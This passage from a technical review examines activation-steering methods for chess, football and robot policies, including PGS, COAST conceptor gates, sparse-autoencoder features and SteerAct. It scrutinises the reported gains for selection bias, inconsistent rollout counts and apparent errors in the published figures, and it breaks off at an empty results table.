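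Applying all three vectors to Maia-1500 together doubled the average gain to 0.80, about the same as for LoRA and fine-tuning. The vectors seem to overlap considerably. By the Fisher approximation, three unrelated edits with a divergence of 0.1 each would together produce about 0.3, and three copies of the same edit would produce 0.9; the measured divergence was 0.69. The vectors may all strengthen a general preference for tactical moves, so the experiment does not show whether edits for unrelated behaviours would combine equally well.

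The chess experiments also tested how many examples PGS needs. With 5 puzzles per theme, the average gain was 0.360, nearly 90% of the gain with 40. It rose to 0.385 with 10 puzzles and 0.396 with 20, and doubling from 40 to 80 added almost nothing. The extra puzzles mainly improved stability, as the standard deviation between fits fell from 0.030 with 5 puzzles to 0.005 with 40.

The choice of layer mattered far more than the choice between 5 and 40 puzzles. PGS gained 0.417 when it edited only the first of the network's six main blocks, but 0.152 when it edited only the last. Editing the final stage, which produces the moves, gained 0.093, and combining three such edits made the correct moves less likely than in the unsteered network. The other methods also did much worse at this final stage than in the early blocks.

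These experiments included no contrastive baseline or random vector, so they compare PGS only with forms of training. The average gain could also come from large improvements on a minority of puzzles, and a higher probability of the correct move in a puzzle does not necessarily mean stronger play.

### Football teams

The football tests used four trained teams that another group had released for the Google Research Football simulator. One team passes defensively, one passes along the flanks, one presses the opponent as a group, and one passes in attack. Poupart and colleagues fitted vectors for three behaviours: completing passes, regaining possession and attempting shots.

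The pressing team gave the clearest result. Unsteered, it completed an average of 6.0 passes in a match against itself. A PGS vector for passing raised the average to 29.8. Over five matches, the increase has a standard error of about 7.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A random vector that changed the action probabilities by nearly the same amount gave an average of 5.6. At a similar divergence, LoRA reached 32.0 and ReFT 16.0. Fine-tuning, the strongest method in the gridworld, did not increase passing and averaged 4.8.

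The steered team attempted 64.0 passes instead of 12.8 and completed about 47% in both cases. Its average goal difference fell from +0.2 to −0.4, a change of about one standard error, so five matches are too few to tell whether the extra passing hurt its results.

The effect also carried over to other opponents. Poupart and colleagues fitted three more passing vectors, each from the pressing team's matches against one of the other teams, and tested each vector against all four opponents. The average number of completed passes rose in all twelve combinations.

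The results were much weaker when they extended the method to every team and behaviour. They fitted each vector either to the team's own matches or to those of the team that was best at the behaviour. The second version excludes the best team itself. The table compares both versions with the unsteered averages, over five matches per entry.

| Team | Behaviour | Unsteered | Vector from own matches | Vector from the best team's matches |
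|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive passing | Completed passes | 116.0 | 133.6 | – |
| Defensive passing | Possession regained | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 |
| Defensive passing | Shots | 7.2 | 5.6 | 13.8 |
| Flank passing | Completed passes | 70.2 | 28.2 | 53.0 |
| Flank passing | Possession regained | 35.6 | 35.0 | 31.6 |
| Flank passing | Shots | 9.4 | 13.4 | 8.8 |
| Pressing | Completed passes | 6.0 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
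| Pressing | Possession regained | 91.6 | 86.2 | – |
| Pressing | Shots | 10.6 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Attacking passing | Completed passes | 49.2 | 64.4 | 49.0 |
| Attacking passing | Possession regained | 40.8 | 42.6 | 43.2 |
| Attacking passing | Shots | 23.6 | 15.2 | – |

The average moved in the intended direction in 5 of 12 cases with vectors from a team's own matches and in 4 of 9 with vectors from the best team's matches, about as often as expected by chance.

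Most of these changes are too small to interpret because matches vary so much. For the pressing team's shots, the difference between the steered and unsteered averages has a standard error of 7.6, against an unsteered average of 10.6, so even a 50% rise would be smaller than one standard error. Only one of the 21 changes exceeds two standard errors, and it is in the wrong direction. The flank-passing team completed 28.2 passes instead of 70.2 after steering meant to make it pass more.

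The pressing team's passing result also depended heavily on how the researchers fitted the vector. In the table, a vector from the team's own matches raised completed passes to only 12.0, compared with 29.8 in the main passing experiment, and a vector from the defensive-passing team's matches raised them to just 7.8. But in another experiment, which used recordings of the defensive-passing team playing against the pressing team, the average rose from 9.0 without steering to 48.2.

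The discount factor γ may explain some of the variation. Poupart and colleagues fitted the passing vector to a single match with seven values of γ. The pressing team completed 29.8 passes at 0.25, but between 7.2 and 9.0 at 0.9 and above, compared with 7.4 unsteered. A high γ credits each action with all the passes over a long period afterwards, including unrelated ones, while a low γ credits only what follows almost immediately, which suits short events such as passes. Regaining possession takes several players and more time, so it is harder to attribute to individual actions.

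One football match contains 6,000 recorded steps, so a few matches provide many more examples than the few used in the gridworld. The unsteered policy averaged 5.2 completed passes. Vectors from half a match and from one match raised the average to 16.0 and 14.6. Vectors from three and five matches raised it to 32.6 and 28.4, with standard deviations above 20.

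## Simulated robot tasks steered from fifteen rollouts

The contrastive methods that failed at the gridworld's fork may do better on robots, whose camera images almost never repeat exactly. Miao and colleagues tested this with their method COAST (May 2026), which fits an edit to fifteen labelled rollouts of a single task.

COAST multiplies the activation by a matrix that combines two conceptors, one for successes and one for failures. Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014) to control recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves.

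### How COAST builds its gate

COAST takes the activations at one layer of the action expert from the fifteen rollouts of the unsteered policy and averages them over the tokens that represent the planned movement. In π0.5, this gives one vector of 1,024 numbers for each denoising step.

COAST then treats successes and failures separately. For each group, it subtracts the group's mean activation and computes the covariance matrix R, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. The group's conceptor is

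C = R (R + a⁻² I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and a is a setting called the aperture. If the activations have variance λ along one of R's main directions, C multiplies that direction by λ / (λ + a⁻²). At an aperture of 0.5, a⁻² is 4, so C multiplies a direction with variance 16 by 0.8 and one with variance 1 by 0.2.

The next step combines the two conceptors into "success and not failure". "Not failure" is I minus the failure conceptor. The "and" of two conceptors A and B is

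(A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

Finally, COAST blends the combined conceptor, C_steer, with the identity and applies the result to the activation h:

h′ = M h, with M = (1 − β) I + β C_steer

The strength β runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1. Most of the settings that Miao and colleagues selected use 0.1 or 0.3.

If the two conceptors have the same main directions, their combination can be calculated with ordinary numbers, one direction at a time. Suppose successes and failures both vary a lot in some direction, and both conceptors have the value 0.8 there. "Not failure" is then 0.2, and combining it with the success value gives 1 / (1/0.8 + 1/0.2 − 1), or about 0.19. If only the successes vary a lot, the values are 0.8 for success and 0.2 for failure, so "not failure" is 0.8 and the combination is about 0.67.

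| Direction varies a lot in | Success value | Failure value | Combined value | Gate at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Successes only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Failures only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Neither group | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

The gate can only shrink directions, because every multiplier lies between 1 − β and 1. It shrinks the success-only direction less than the shared one, which leaves the success-only direction about 19% larger relative to the shared one. The layers of π0.5 rescale their input to a standard size, so the next layer should respond mainly to these relative differences. But later layers add their own results at full size, so they gain some weight compared with the layers before the edit.

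In practice, the combined conceptor is close to zero in most directions. On one set of tasks, even at the widest aperture, its average value was 0.09 at the layer where that average was highest. A gate at strength 0.1 would then multiply a typical direction by about 0.91. COAST therefore shrinks the activation by roughly a tenth in all but a few directions.

COAST also uses different information from difference-in-means steering. It centres each group on its own mean, so the gap between the two means has no effect on the conceptors. If successes clustered around 5 in some direction and failures around 1, with the same spread, COAST would treat the direction as shared. Miao and colleagues assume that activations vary most in the directions that matter for the outcome. Lighting and object positions also make activations vary, and the "not failure" step removes that variation only if it appears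 in the failures too.

The published code could break the rule that the gate only shrinks activations, because it replaces the inverses with pseudoinverses, which turn a value of exactly zero into zero instead of infinity. Zeros are common when there are fewer activation vectors than dimensions. Three successful runs of about 100 vectors each would leave the success conceptor at zero in more than 700 of 1,024 directions. The algebra gives such a direction a combined value of 0. But if its failure value were 0.2, the code as printed would give 1 / (0 + 1.25 − 1) = 4, and a gate at strength 0.3 would almost double the activations along that direction. Miao and colleagues state that all values stay between 0 and 1 and that they saw no numerical problems, so the code they ran may handle this case differently.

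### Gains on three sets of tasks

Miao and colleagues used three sets of simulated tasks. MetaWorld has 45 short tabletop tasks, such as pushing a mug. LIBERO-10 has ten longer household tasks, most of which involve several objects. The seven kitchen tasks they took from RoboCasa change the layout, objects, textures and lighting with every run. They steered three vision-language-action models, π0.5, π0-FAST and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, as well as Diffusion Policy, which generates movements by denoising but does not build on a vision-language model. They also tried COAST on a physical arm.

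Miao and colleagues deliberately undertrained the policies for MetaWorld and LIBERO because fully trained models succeed so often on these tasks that fifteen rollouts would contain few failures. They stopped training π0.5 after 5,000 of 30,000 steps on MetaWorld and after 2,000 of 30,000 on LIBERO. The gains on these two benchmarks show what steering adds to a partly trained policy, but anyone with the training data could finish the training instead. The RoboCasa policies were fully trained and still failed often, which is closer to the situation where someone would need steering.

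Miao and colleagues tried three versions of COAST. The global version applies one gate at every denoising step, and the per-step version fits a separate gate for each step. The positive-only version uses only the success conceptor. The table gives the average success rate of the unsteered policy and the change in percentage points under each method. The MetaWorld rows cover the ten tasks on which they compared all the methods.

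| Tasks and policy | Unsteered | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Difference-in-means | Sparse autoencoder | COAST, global | COAST, per-step | COAST, positive-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld, π0.5 | 69% | −16 | +10 | +8 | +25 | +25 | +13 |
| MetaWorld, π0-FAST | 71% | +5 | 0 | +8 | +11 | +8 | +10 |
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 43% | −3 | +4 | +17 | +33 | +37 | +20 |
| LIBERO-10, π0-FAST | 65% | −3 | +10 | +15 | +23 | +23 | +13 |
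| RoboCasa, π0.5 | 40% | −9 | +2 | +9 | +15 | +15 | +16 |
| RoboCasa, GR00T N1.5 | 59% | −9 | +3 | +10 | +16 | +12 | +14 |
| RoboCasa, Diffusion Policy | 32% | – | +4 | +10 | +13 | +14 | +7 |

The largest gain was on LIBERO, where per-step gates raised π0.5 from 43% to 80%. On RoboCasa, the best version for each policy added 14 to 16 points. Miao and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 points in their abstract, which matches the mean of the seven rows when the best version is used in each.

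Steering raised π0.5's success rate from 57% to 82% on the 26 MetaWorld tasks where it was used, including the ten above. π0.5 already performed well on the other 19 tasks. Including their unsteered results, the average over all 45 tasks rose from 73% to 86% with the global gate.

The failures helped a lot on LIBERO with π0.5, where the per-step gates beat the positive-only gate by 17 points, but they made little difference for either vision-language-action model on RoboCasa. The positive-only gate was the best of the three for π0.5 on RoboCasa, although Miao and colleagues write that the contrastive versions consistently do better. It also appeared safe on MetaWorld, where success did not fall on any of 18 tasks in which the unsteered policy already succeeded in at least two thirds of runs. But those results are the best of six settings per task, so a single setting chosen in advance might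 have lowered success on some tasks.

### Which rollouts the success rates come from

Miao and colleagues say they used fifteen rollouts per task for fitting and choosing settings, and kept thirty new ones strictly for testing. The published numbers do not match this description.

All thirty COAST results for π0.5 on LIBERO are multiples of 1/15, as are all 78 on the steered MetaWorld tasks. These rates almost certainly come from fifteen rollouts each, because with thirty, about half the results should have an odd number of successes and so not be multiples of 1/15. The π0-FAST results on MetaWorld are multiples of 1/16, and one appendix gives sixteen rollouts for them. The rates for fine-tuning and for Diffusion Policy include odd multiples of 1/30, as expected with thirty rollouts.

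Some of the unsteered rates seem to come from the fitting rollouts. For both policies on LIBERO and for π0-FAST on MetaWorld, the unsteered rate equals the share of successes among the fitting rollouts on every listed task, and thirty matches are too many to be a coincidence. In these cases the baseline and the steered policy probably didn't face the same test scenes. This adds modest noise to an average over ten tasks, where the baseline has a standard error of about 4 points, but a lot of noise to the result for a single task. On RoboCasa, where the baseline came from separate runs, unsteered π0.5 switched on the kettle in 2 of 15 fitting rollouts but in a third of the baseline runs.

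The choice of settings matters more. In one appendix, Miao and colleagues write that they chose the layer, aperture and strength on the fitting rollouts and then tested only that combination. But those rollouts are recordings of the unsteered policy, so they cannot be used to rank steered settings. Elsewhere they describe the MetaWorld figures for both policies as the best success rate over a sweep of settings. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the settings used for the global results match those listed separately as having the best rollout success on all ten tasks. The appendices do not establish how the settings were chosen, but most of the reported rates are probably the highest from each sweep.

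Picking the setting with the highest success rate can make a method appear to help when it doesn't. Suppose a gate has no effect, the policy succeeds half the time, and someone tests each setting on fifteen independent rollouts. The best of four settings will then average 63%, the best of nine 69%, and the best of thirty 76%. If the settings were tested on the same scenes, their results would be correlated and the inflation would be smaller.

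The π0.5 sweep on MetaWorld had nine settings for each version of COAST, and the LIBERO sweep apparently had thirty. Selecting among settings in this way can't easily explain a gain of 37 points on LIBERO, but it could easily explain the gains of about 16 points for π0.5 and GR00T on RoboCasa. The significance tests that Miao and colleagues report do not correct for this selection.

The other steering methods had the same advantage, but to a lesser degree. Miao and colleagues state that they picked the best strength for difference-in-means and the sparse autoencoder on each task's evaluation runs. They tried four strengths, all at layer 11 in π0.5. COAST could also use layer 5, which had the best global gate on six of the ten LIBERO tasks. The sizes of the edits were not matched either. Both baselines add a unit vector scaled by a strength of at most 1 or 2, regardless of the activation's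 length, while COAST's change grows with the activation. The comparison had no KL budget, so some of COAST's lead may come from a wider search and a larger edit.

The shortcut based on the geometry of the activations gives a more cautious estimate. On LIBERO, it reached 92% of the full sweep's success rate. If the full sweep succeeded 76% of the time, the shortcut succeeded about 70% of the time, 27 points above the baseline. The shortcut still compares several combinations, so it reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

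Miao and colleagues also report inconsistent figures for how much COAST slows the policy. They put the slowdown below 1% in one appendix but measured 24% in another, from 127 to 158 milliseconds per call. The other two steering methods slowed the policy by nearly the same amount, and they attribute this slowdown to the software hook that any such edit needs.

### Fine-tuning on the policy's own successes

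Fine-tuning made the policy worse in five of the six comparisons. The worst case was π0.5 on MetaWorld, where average success fell from 69% to 53% and success at one disassembly task fell from 60% to 10%. This is surprising because in the gridworld, fine-tuning on two demonstrations worked about as well as PGS.

Miao and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting. They ran the policy on each task, kept only the successful runs, and trained a LoRA adapter to reproduce the movements in them. Training took 200 steps with eight samples each. MetaWorld had about 150 training samples per task, so each was used about eleven times. LIBERO had about 600, so each was used fewer than three times, and the loss was only 3 points. But the loss was 9 points on RoboCasa, which had about as many samples as LIBERO, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation.

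The policy also had little to learn from the data, which contained only its own successes and therefore no movements it could not already produce. This recipe discards failures, which make up almost all the rollouts on a task where the policy rarely succeeds. Fine-tuning was also fragile. In early trials that updated the image encoder as well, success at pushing a coffee mug fell from 83% to zero, so Miao and colleagues froze the encoder.

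However, the comparison favours steering because fine-tuning used one fixed recipe for every task, while each steering method could use the best of several settings. A researcher who checked the fine-tuned policy on a few new rollouts could have stopped earlier or kept the original weights. The amount of data is also unclear, because Miao and colleagues give fifteen rollouts per task in the main text but thirty in the appendix. The appendix describes the fine-tuning recipe only for π0.5, although the results also include π0-FAST and GR00T.

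These results show only that fine-tuning a large robot policy on a handful of its own successes can easily damage it, and that steering from the same kind of data did better. They do not show how COAST compares with fine-tuning on fifteen demonstrations by a skilled human operator, which would contain movements the policy had not yet learned.

### One success and fourteen failures

The most striking result comes from a LIBERO task in which the robot puts two mugs on plates. Unsteered π0.5 succeeded once in fifteen attempts. With a gate fitted to that one success and the fourteen failures, it succeeded 60% of the time.

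Choosing the best setting is unlikely to explain this. Even if the true unsteered success rate were 20%, the best of thirty useless settings would have only about a 2% chance of reaching nine successes in fifteen rollouts. Difference-in-means would have trouble with such data, because a single run supplies the entire positive average. COAST instead subtracts that run's mean, which removes anything that stays fixed throughout, and measures how activations vary during the run.

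Most of the information probably came from the failures. The positive-only gate, which uses just the successful run, reached 20% on the same task. Miao and colleagues suggest that fourteen failures are enough to estimate the failure conceptor well, and that this conceptor accounts for most of the effect.

They also tested a gate fitted from failures alone, on four MetaWorld tasks where π0-FAST never succeeded in sixteen attempts. This gate only suppresses failure directions. Success rose to 38% on turning a dial, 12% on pulling a handle and 6% on picking an object out of a hole, and stayed at zero on assembly. The 6% is a single success in sixteen, after a sweep of settings, so only the dial result is much evidence that the gate helped.

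The two-mug task should not have had a contrastive gate under the method's own rules. Miao and colleagues state that they excluded LIBERO tasks with fewer than three successes or fewer than three failures. Yet they report contrastive results for this task, another LIBERO task with two successes, and two RoboCasa tasks with two successes each. They also report difference-in-means results for the same tasks, although they required three successes and three failures for that method too.

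Overall, tasks with few successes gained the most. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign that COAST is most useful for policies that often fail. It is encouraging that so few successes are enough, but tasks with low success rates also have the most room to improve. A low count in fifteen rollouts is also sometimes bad luck, in which case the next fifteen would probably go better even without steering.

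### Gates with random directions

A gate might help simply by weakening one layer, regardless of which directions it preserves. To test this, Miao and colleagues built gates that applied COAST's multipliers to random directions. For each task, they report the best result from a sweep, as they do for COAST.

On RoboCasa, GR00T averaged 58% with the random gates, 59% unsteered and 75% with COAST. Over the 26 steered MetaWorld tasks, π0.5 averaged 55% with random gates, 58% unsteered and 80% with COAST. Miao and colleagues conclude that an arbitrary gate of this shape doesn't help.

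The individual MetaWorld tasks are less tidy. Miao and colleagues list ten of the 26, and on these the random gates helped considerably:

| Method | Average over the ten listed tasks | Average over all 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 36% | 58% |
| Random gate | 61% | 55% |
| Difference-in-means | 50% | 68% |
| COAST, global | 79% | 80% |

For the average over all 26 tasks to fall below the baseline, the random gates must have lowered success on the other sixteen from about 71% to about 51%. They seem to hurt on tasks the policy already does well, while helping on those where it is weak. Part of the improvement may come from selecting the best of nine settings. If the true success rate were 36% under every setting, the best of the nine would still appear to gain about 18 points by chance, compared with the 25 points measured. The rest may be a real benefit of weakening the layer in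 an undertrained policy.

COAST's lead over the random gates is therefore better evidence than its lead over the unsteered policy, because choosing the best setting inflates the scores of both COAST and the random gates. COAST leads the random gates by 18 points on the ten listed tasks, 25 on all 26, and 17 on GR00T. If the sweeps were of similar size, the choice of directions matters a good deal. Difference-in-means beat COAST on two of the ten listed tasks, pulling a lever (80% against 60%) and inserting a peg (53% against 47%), although Miao and colleagues write that neither alternative wins any row.

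Miao and colleagues also steered Diffusion Policy at five stages of its training, with thirty rollouts per result, and report the best setting for each of the seven RoboCasa tasks. Steering usually helped, and on opening a stand mixer it raised the success rate by more than 20 points at every stage. But in three cases even the best setting did slightly worse than no steering, by about one rollout in thirty, so the claim that the steered policy always matches or beats the original is a little too strong.

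### Overlap between successes and failures

To predict which tasks would benefit, Miao and colleagues measured the overlap between the success and failure conceptors, where 1 means the two are identical up to a scale factor. Across the steered MetaWorld tasks, gains tended to be larger when the overlap was greater (rank correlation 0.59). Their explanation is that a policy with little overlap has already separated the two outcomes, while one with a lot of overlap has a small difference between them that COAST can bring out.

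The number of failures could also explain this correlation. A task with fourteen successes and one failure has a failure conceptor based on a single run, which may cover fewer directions and overlap less with the success conceptor. Steering can also improve that task by at most a few points, because the policy's success rate is already near 100%. Comparing tasks with similar unsteered success rates would separate the two explanations, but Miao and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

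They also plotted activations along the main directions of the combined conceptor. In successful steered runs, the activations stayed close to those of unsteered successes, while in failed steered runs they often drifted back towards those of unsteered failures. This fits with the gate moving the policy into a better region. But a robot that has grasped its mug sees different images from one that has dropped it, so activations in successful runs would resemble each other whatever caused the success.

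### Gates borrowed from other tasks

A gate fitted to one task might help with another if the two tasks fail in similar ways. Miao and colleagues tested this with π0.5 within LIBERO and within RoboCasa. For each target task, they list the two source tasks whose gates gave the largest gains, which they describe as changes from the target's unsteered rate.

Many of those gains are impossible, because adding them to the unsteered success rates in the main results gives more than 100% in 13 of the 34 cases and less than zero in one. For instance, the task of putting soup and cheese in a basket has an unsteered success rate of 80% and a reported gain of 67 points.

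All 34 figures make sense if the gains are measured from the source task's unsteered success rate instead. The gate for soup and cheese came from a task with two moka pots, where the unsteered policy succeeds 20% of the time, so a gain of 67 points would mean a success rate of 87%. The table shows how the two readings differ.

| Target task (unsteered rate) | Source of the gate (unsteered rate) | Reported gain | Success if measured from the target's rate | Success if measured from the source's rate |
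|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and cheese in basket (80%) | Two moka pots (20%) | +67 | 147% | 87% |
| Cheese and butter in basket (60%) | Mug in microwave (13%) | +80 | 140% | 93% |
| Two moka pots (20%) | Mug and pudding (53%) | −6 | 14% | 47% |
| Open stand mixer (67%) | Set up coffee mug (13%) | +54 | 121% | 67% |
| Set up coffee mug (13%) | Open drawer (53%) | −20 | −7% | 33% |

This would also explain why the coffee task is the best source for five of the other six RoboCasa tasks. It has the lowest unsteered rate of the seven, and subtracting a lower rate makes the gain look larger. Miao and colleagues have not confirmed such an error, but any interpretation that uses the target's published rate must be wrong.

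On the corrected reading, transfer still works, but the gains are smaller. The top-ranked borrowed gates on LIBERO raise success by an average of 29 points instead of the reported 49. Gates fitted to the task itself add 39, so borrowed gates keep most of the gain, as Miao and colleagues state. The two-mug task would reach 73% with a gate from the microwave task, more than with the gate fitted to its own single success. On RoboCasa the average gain falls from 33 points to 11, and the stand mixer task does not improve. These are the best results from many combinations of source task and version, so a source chosen in advance would probably do worse.

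Miao and colleagues propose that steering transfers because the source and target tasks fail in similar ways. They measured how much of the source's failure conceptor lies within the target's, and this overlap correlated with the gain from transfer at 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa. The same measure for successes showed almost no correlation. Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in gains. If the calculation used gains measured from the source's success rate, the correlation would also partly reflect how badly the policy did on the source task.

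Their account of the geometry is inconsistent. In the abstract, they write that failures share structure across tasks while successes are mostly specific to each task. But they write of their plot of LIBERO activations that successes cluster uniformly across tasks while failures spread into regions specific to each one. The experiments give some support to the claim that a gate can help on a task it was not fitted to, but they do not establish why.

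## Simulated robot tasks steered through one internal feature

COAST rescales an activation in every direction. A narrower approach raises or lowers one feature, a direction that becomes active in recognisable situations, such as when the gripper is above an object. Early experiments tested whether changing features alters how a robot moves. Zhou and colleagues built SteerAct to raise the robot's success rate by adjusting one feature per task.

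### Features that change how a robot moves

Each transformer layer contains a feedforward block whose output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input. To identify features, Häon and colleagues treated each vector as if it were the model's final output and listed the tokens it would make most likely. They then grouped vectors whose top tokens related to "fast", "slow" or "up", and steered the policy by setting every multiplier in a group to the same constant.

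In simulation, they steered OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, on the ten long LIBERO tasks. On average, the end of the robot's arm moved 28% farther with the "fast" group than with the "slow" group. This compares two edits with each other, so it does not show how much either one changed the robot's unsteered behaviour. They report p < 0.001 for every comparison, but the smallest effect was 0.09 standard deviations. With 100 rollouts per setting, an effect that small could be so significant only if the paired runs were almost identical or the test counted time steps as separate samples. They did not report task success, which does not necessarily improve when a robot moves faster.

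In *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, Khan, Boskov and colleagues (2025) used contrast pairs with similar scenes and instructions, where the robot opened its gripper in one member and closed it in the other. They converted the activations into sparse-autoencoder features and dropped features that rarely fired, or that often fired in both members of a pair. They then averaged the differences between the pairs' members in the remaining features. To steer, they added this average to the current features and decoded the result back into an activation.

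In the one simulated task tested, putting a carrot on a plate, the gripper stayed open for longer with the edit. The test did not measure how often the carrot reached the plate, which requires the gripper to close on the carrot first. The edit also changed several features besides the one identified as most important.

Khan and colleagues took their autoencoder from a text-only Llama 3 model, although the policy had since learned to control a robot. Decoding replaces the whole activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so anything the autoencoder cannot represent is lost, even at a steering strength of zero. They compared the steered policy only with the original one, so part of the difference may come from this lost information.

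In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the robot policy π0.5. They recorded these activations on 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations, averaged them over the tokens at each time step, and looked for features that represent general skills. Other papers call the method DrVLA, after the team's software.

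They summarised each feature by four numbers: the share of episodes in which it fires, how many times it switches on per episode, how strongly it fires, and how long it stays on. A classifier trained on 30 hand-labelled features then sorted the rest into general features and memorised ones, which respond to one scene or a few similar episodes. In one layer, it labelled 32 of 2,044 features as general and the other 98% as memorised. For a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a larger and more varied set of real robot recordings, the memorised share in the same layer was 95%.

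These shares depend heavily on the classifier. The published formula classifies a feature that switches on exactly once in every LIBERO episode as memorised unless its peak activation averages about 1 or more. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that some features seem general but fire only at the start or end of an episode. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four measures and three others to compare different kinds of robot policy.

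Swann and colleagues steered each of two general features on three LIBERO tasks. One feature normally fires when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. When they added its direction throughout the run, the robot moved to the object and hovered there without picking it up. The other feature fires while the robot carries an object to its destination. Adding its direction made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one task the robot pushed the basket out of the way.

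These experiments show that a feature can control a recognisable part of the task, but the behaviour they produced would prevent the robot from finishing. Swann and colleagues report no success rates, and on their project page they defend the work as a way to understand policies even though it does not directly improve performance. They also found that many features with a clear meaning had weak or unpredictable effects when steered, so a feature's meaning is a poor guide to whether steering it will help. Timing also matters because the hovering feature is useful just before a grasp but harmful if it stays on.

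### How SteerAct describes a feature over time

Zhou and colleagues look for a feature whose activity rises and falls differently in successful and failed rollouts, regardless of what the feature represents. At each policy call, they record the feature's intensity, which is its average positive activation over the tokens. They then describe the resulting series by the order of its values, ignoring their size.

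Suppose that a feature has these intensities over seven decisions in two rollouts:

A: 1, 2, 4, 6, 5, 3, 0

B: 1, 4, 2, 6, 0, 5, 3

Both series contain the same numbers, so they have the same average, 3. SteerAct divides each series into overlapping triples. The first triple in A is (1, 2, 4), which goes from low to middle to high. The first in B is (1, 4, 2), which goes from low to high to middle. Three different values can come in six orders, and SteerAct calculates how often each order occurs.

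| Measurement for neighbouring triples | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Low, middle, high | 0.4 | 0 |
| Low, high, middle | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Middle, low, high | 0 | 0.2 |
| Middle, high, low | 0 | 0.2 |
| High, low, middle | 0 | 0.2 |
| High, middle, low | 0.4 | 0 |
| Entropy | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Share of triples with ties | 0 | 0 |
| Any triple available (1 = yes) | 1 | 1 |

Entropy measures how evenly the triples are spread over the six orders, from 0 if all have the same order to 1 if every order is equally common. SteerAct repeats the nine measurements for triples that skip every other value, such as (1, 4, 5) in A. The two sets of measurements form a descriptor of 18 numbers, which SteerAct can compare between rollouts of different lengths.

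The descriptor ignores size, so a weakly active feature can have the same descriptor as a strongly active one. When two values are equal, SteerAct ranks the earlier one lower, so three zeros in a row count as low, middle, high, just as three rising values would. Sparse features are often zero, and only the share of ties distinguishes a silent feature from a steadily rising one with the same frequencies.

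### Choosing one feature from 24 rollouts

For each candidate feature, SteerAct computes one descriptor per rollout and gives the feature a score:

score = 2 × (average distance between a success and a failure) − (average distance between two successes) − (average distance between two failures)

The score is high when successes resemble each other, failures resemble each other, and the two groups differ. If the outcomes were unrelated to the feature, the score would average about zero.

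With thousands of candidate features, however, some will score well by chance. The autoencoder has eight times as many features as the activation has numbers, so the 2,048-number activations in the vision-language part of π0.5 give 16,384 features. Zhou and colleagues require at least two successes and two failures among the 24 rollouts. Suppose two rollouts succeed and some measurement of each feature ranks the rollouts at random. The two successes would take the top two places for one feature in 276, or about 59 of the 16,384. With twelve successes and twelve failures, even one perfect separation by chance would be unlikely. The choice of feature is therefore much less certain on tasks where the policy almost always fails or succeeds.

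### When to steer and how strongly

For the chosen feature, SteerAct stores the descriptors of the successful and failed rollouts. It updates a new run's descriptor after each decision and steers only while two conditions hold, which Zhou and colleagues call the support gate and the failure gate.

The support gate keeps SteerAct from acting on too little evidence. After three decisions there is only one neighbouring triple, so its order has a frequency of 100%, which is weak evidence about the rest of the run. SteerAct therefore adds ½ to the count for each order and draws 500 sets of frequencies that are plausible given those counts. After one triple, the frequency of its order averages 0.375 across these sets, with a standard deviation of 0.22. If 8 of 20 triples had that order, the average would be nearly the same, 0.37, but the standard deviation would fall to 0.10.

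SteerAct turns each set into a descriptor and checks whether enough of the stored rollouts lie within a fixed distance of it. The gate opens when at least 65% of the 500 descriptors pass this check for several decisions in a row. The gate can stay closed during a long run that resembles none of the stored rollouts. The calculation treats triples as independent although neighbouring triples share two values, so it tends to overstate the evidence.

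The failure gate opens when, again for several decisions in a row, the current descriptor is closer on average to its nearest failures than to its nearest successes. Both comparisons are between an unfinished run and finished ones, so if a feature normally rises early and falls late, a run that is going well may look unusual halfway through.

When both gates are open, SteerAct searches strengths from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.5. For each strength α, it predicts the feature's new intensity as

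predicted intensity = max(0, y + αρc)

where y is the current intensity, ρ is the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and c is how much one unit of strength raises the feature on an active token. It puts this value at the end of the series, recomputes the descriptor, and picks the strength that brings the descriptor closest to the successes. It then adds the feature's direction, multiplied by that strength, to the policy's activations. A negative strength suppresses the feature.

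Many of the 41 strengths in the search produce the same result. In series B, suppose that the first five decisions have passed, the current intensity is 5, and each unit of strength changes it by 0.4. The current value completes two triples, (6, 0, 5) and (4, 6, 5). The order within these triples changes only if the value rises above 6 or drops below 4, which takes a strength above 2.5 or below −2.5. All strengths from 3 to 10 therefore produce the same descriptor. In general, the new value is compared with only three earlier ones, so there are at most four distinct results unless it equals one of them. The published formula does not specify which strength to use when several produce the best result, even though an edit at strength 10 is more than three times as large as one at strength 3.

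After each edit, SteerAct measures the feature again and stores the edited value in the history. The failure gate may therefore close because steering has made the history resemble a success, even if the robot is doing no better. Zhou and colleagues note that the search evaluates a change in the feature's statistics and does not predict the robot's next actions or its success.

### Gains on simulated tasks

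Zhou and colleagues tested nine tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, where robots use two-fingered grippers, and nine from DexJoCo, where they use dexterous hands. They steered π0.5 and Fast-WAM, a world-action model that learns both to act in a scene and to predict how it will change. Each success rate comes from 200 rollouts that were not used to choose the feature, and the control settings were the same for every task. The results are therefore much less subject to selection bias than those from the per-task sweeps used for COAST.

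The table gives average success rates. SteerAct normally edits the part of the policy that encodes the images and instruction. The last column shows a version that edits the action expert instead.

| Tasks and policy | Unsteered | DrVLA | SteerAct | SteerAct in the action expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
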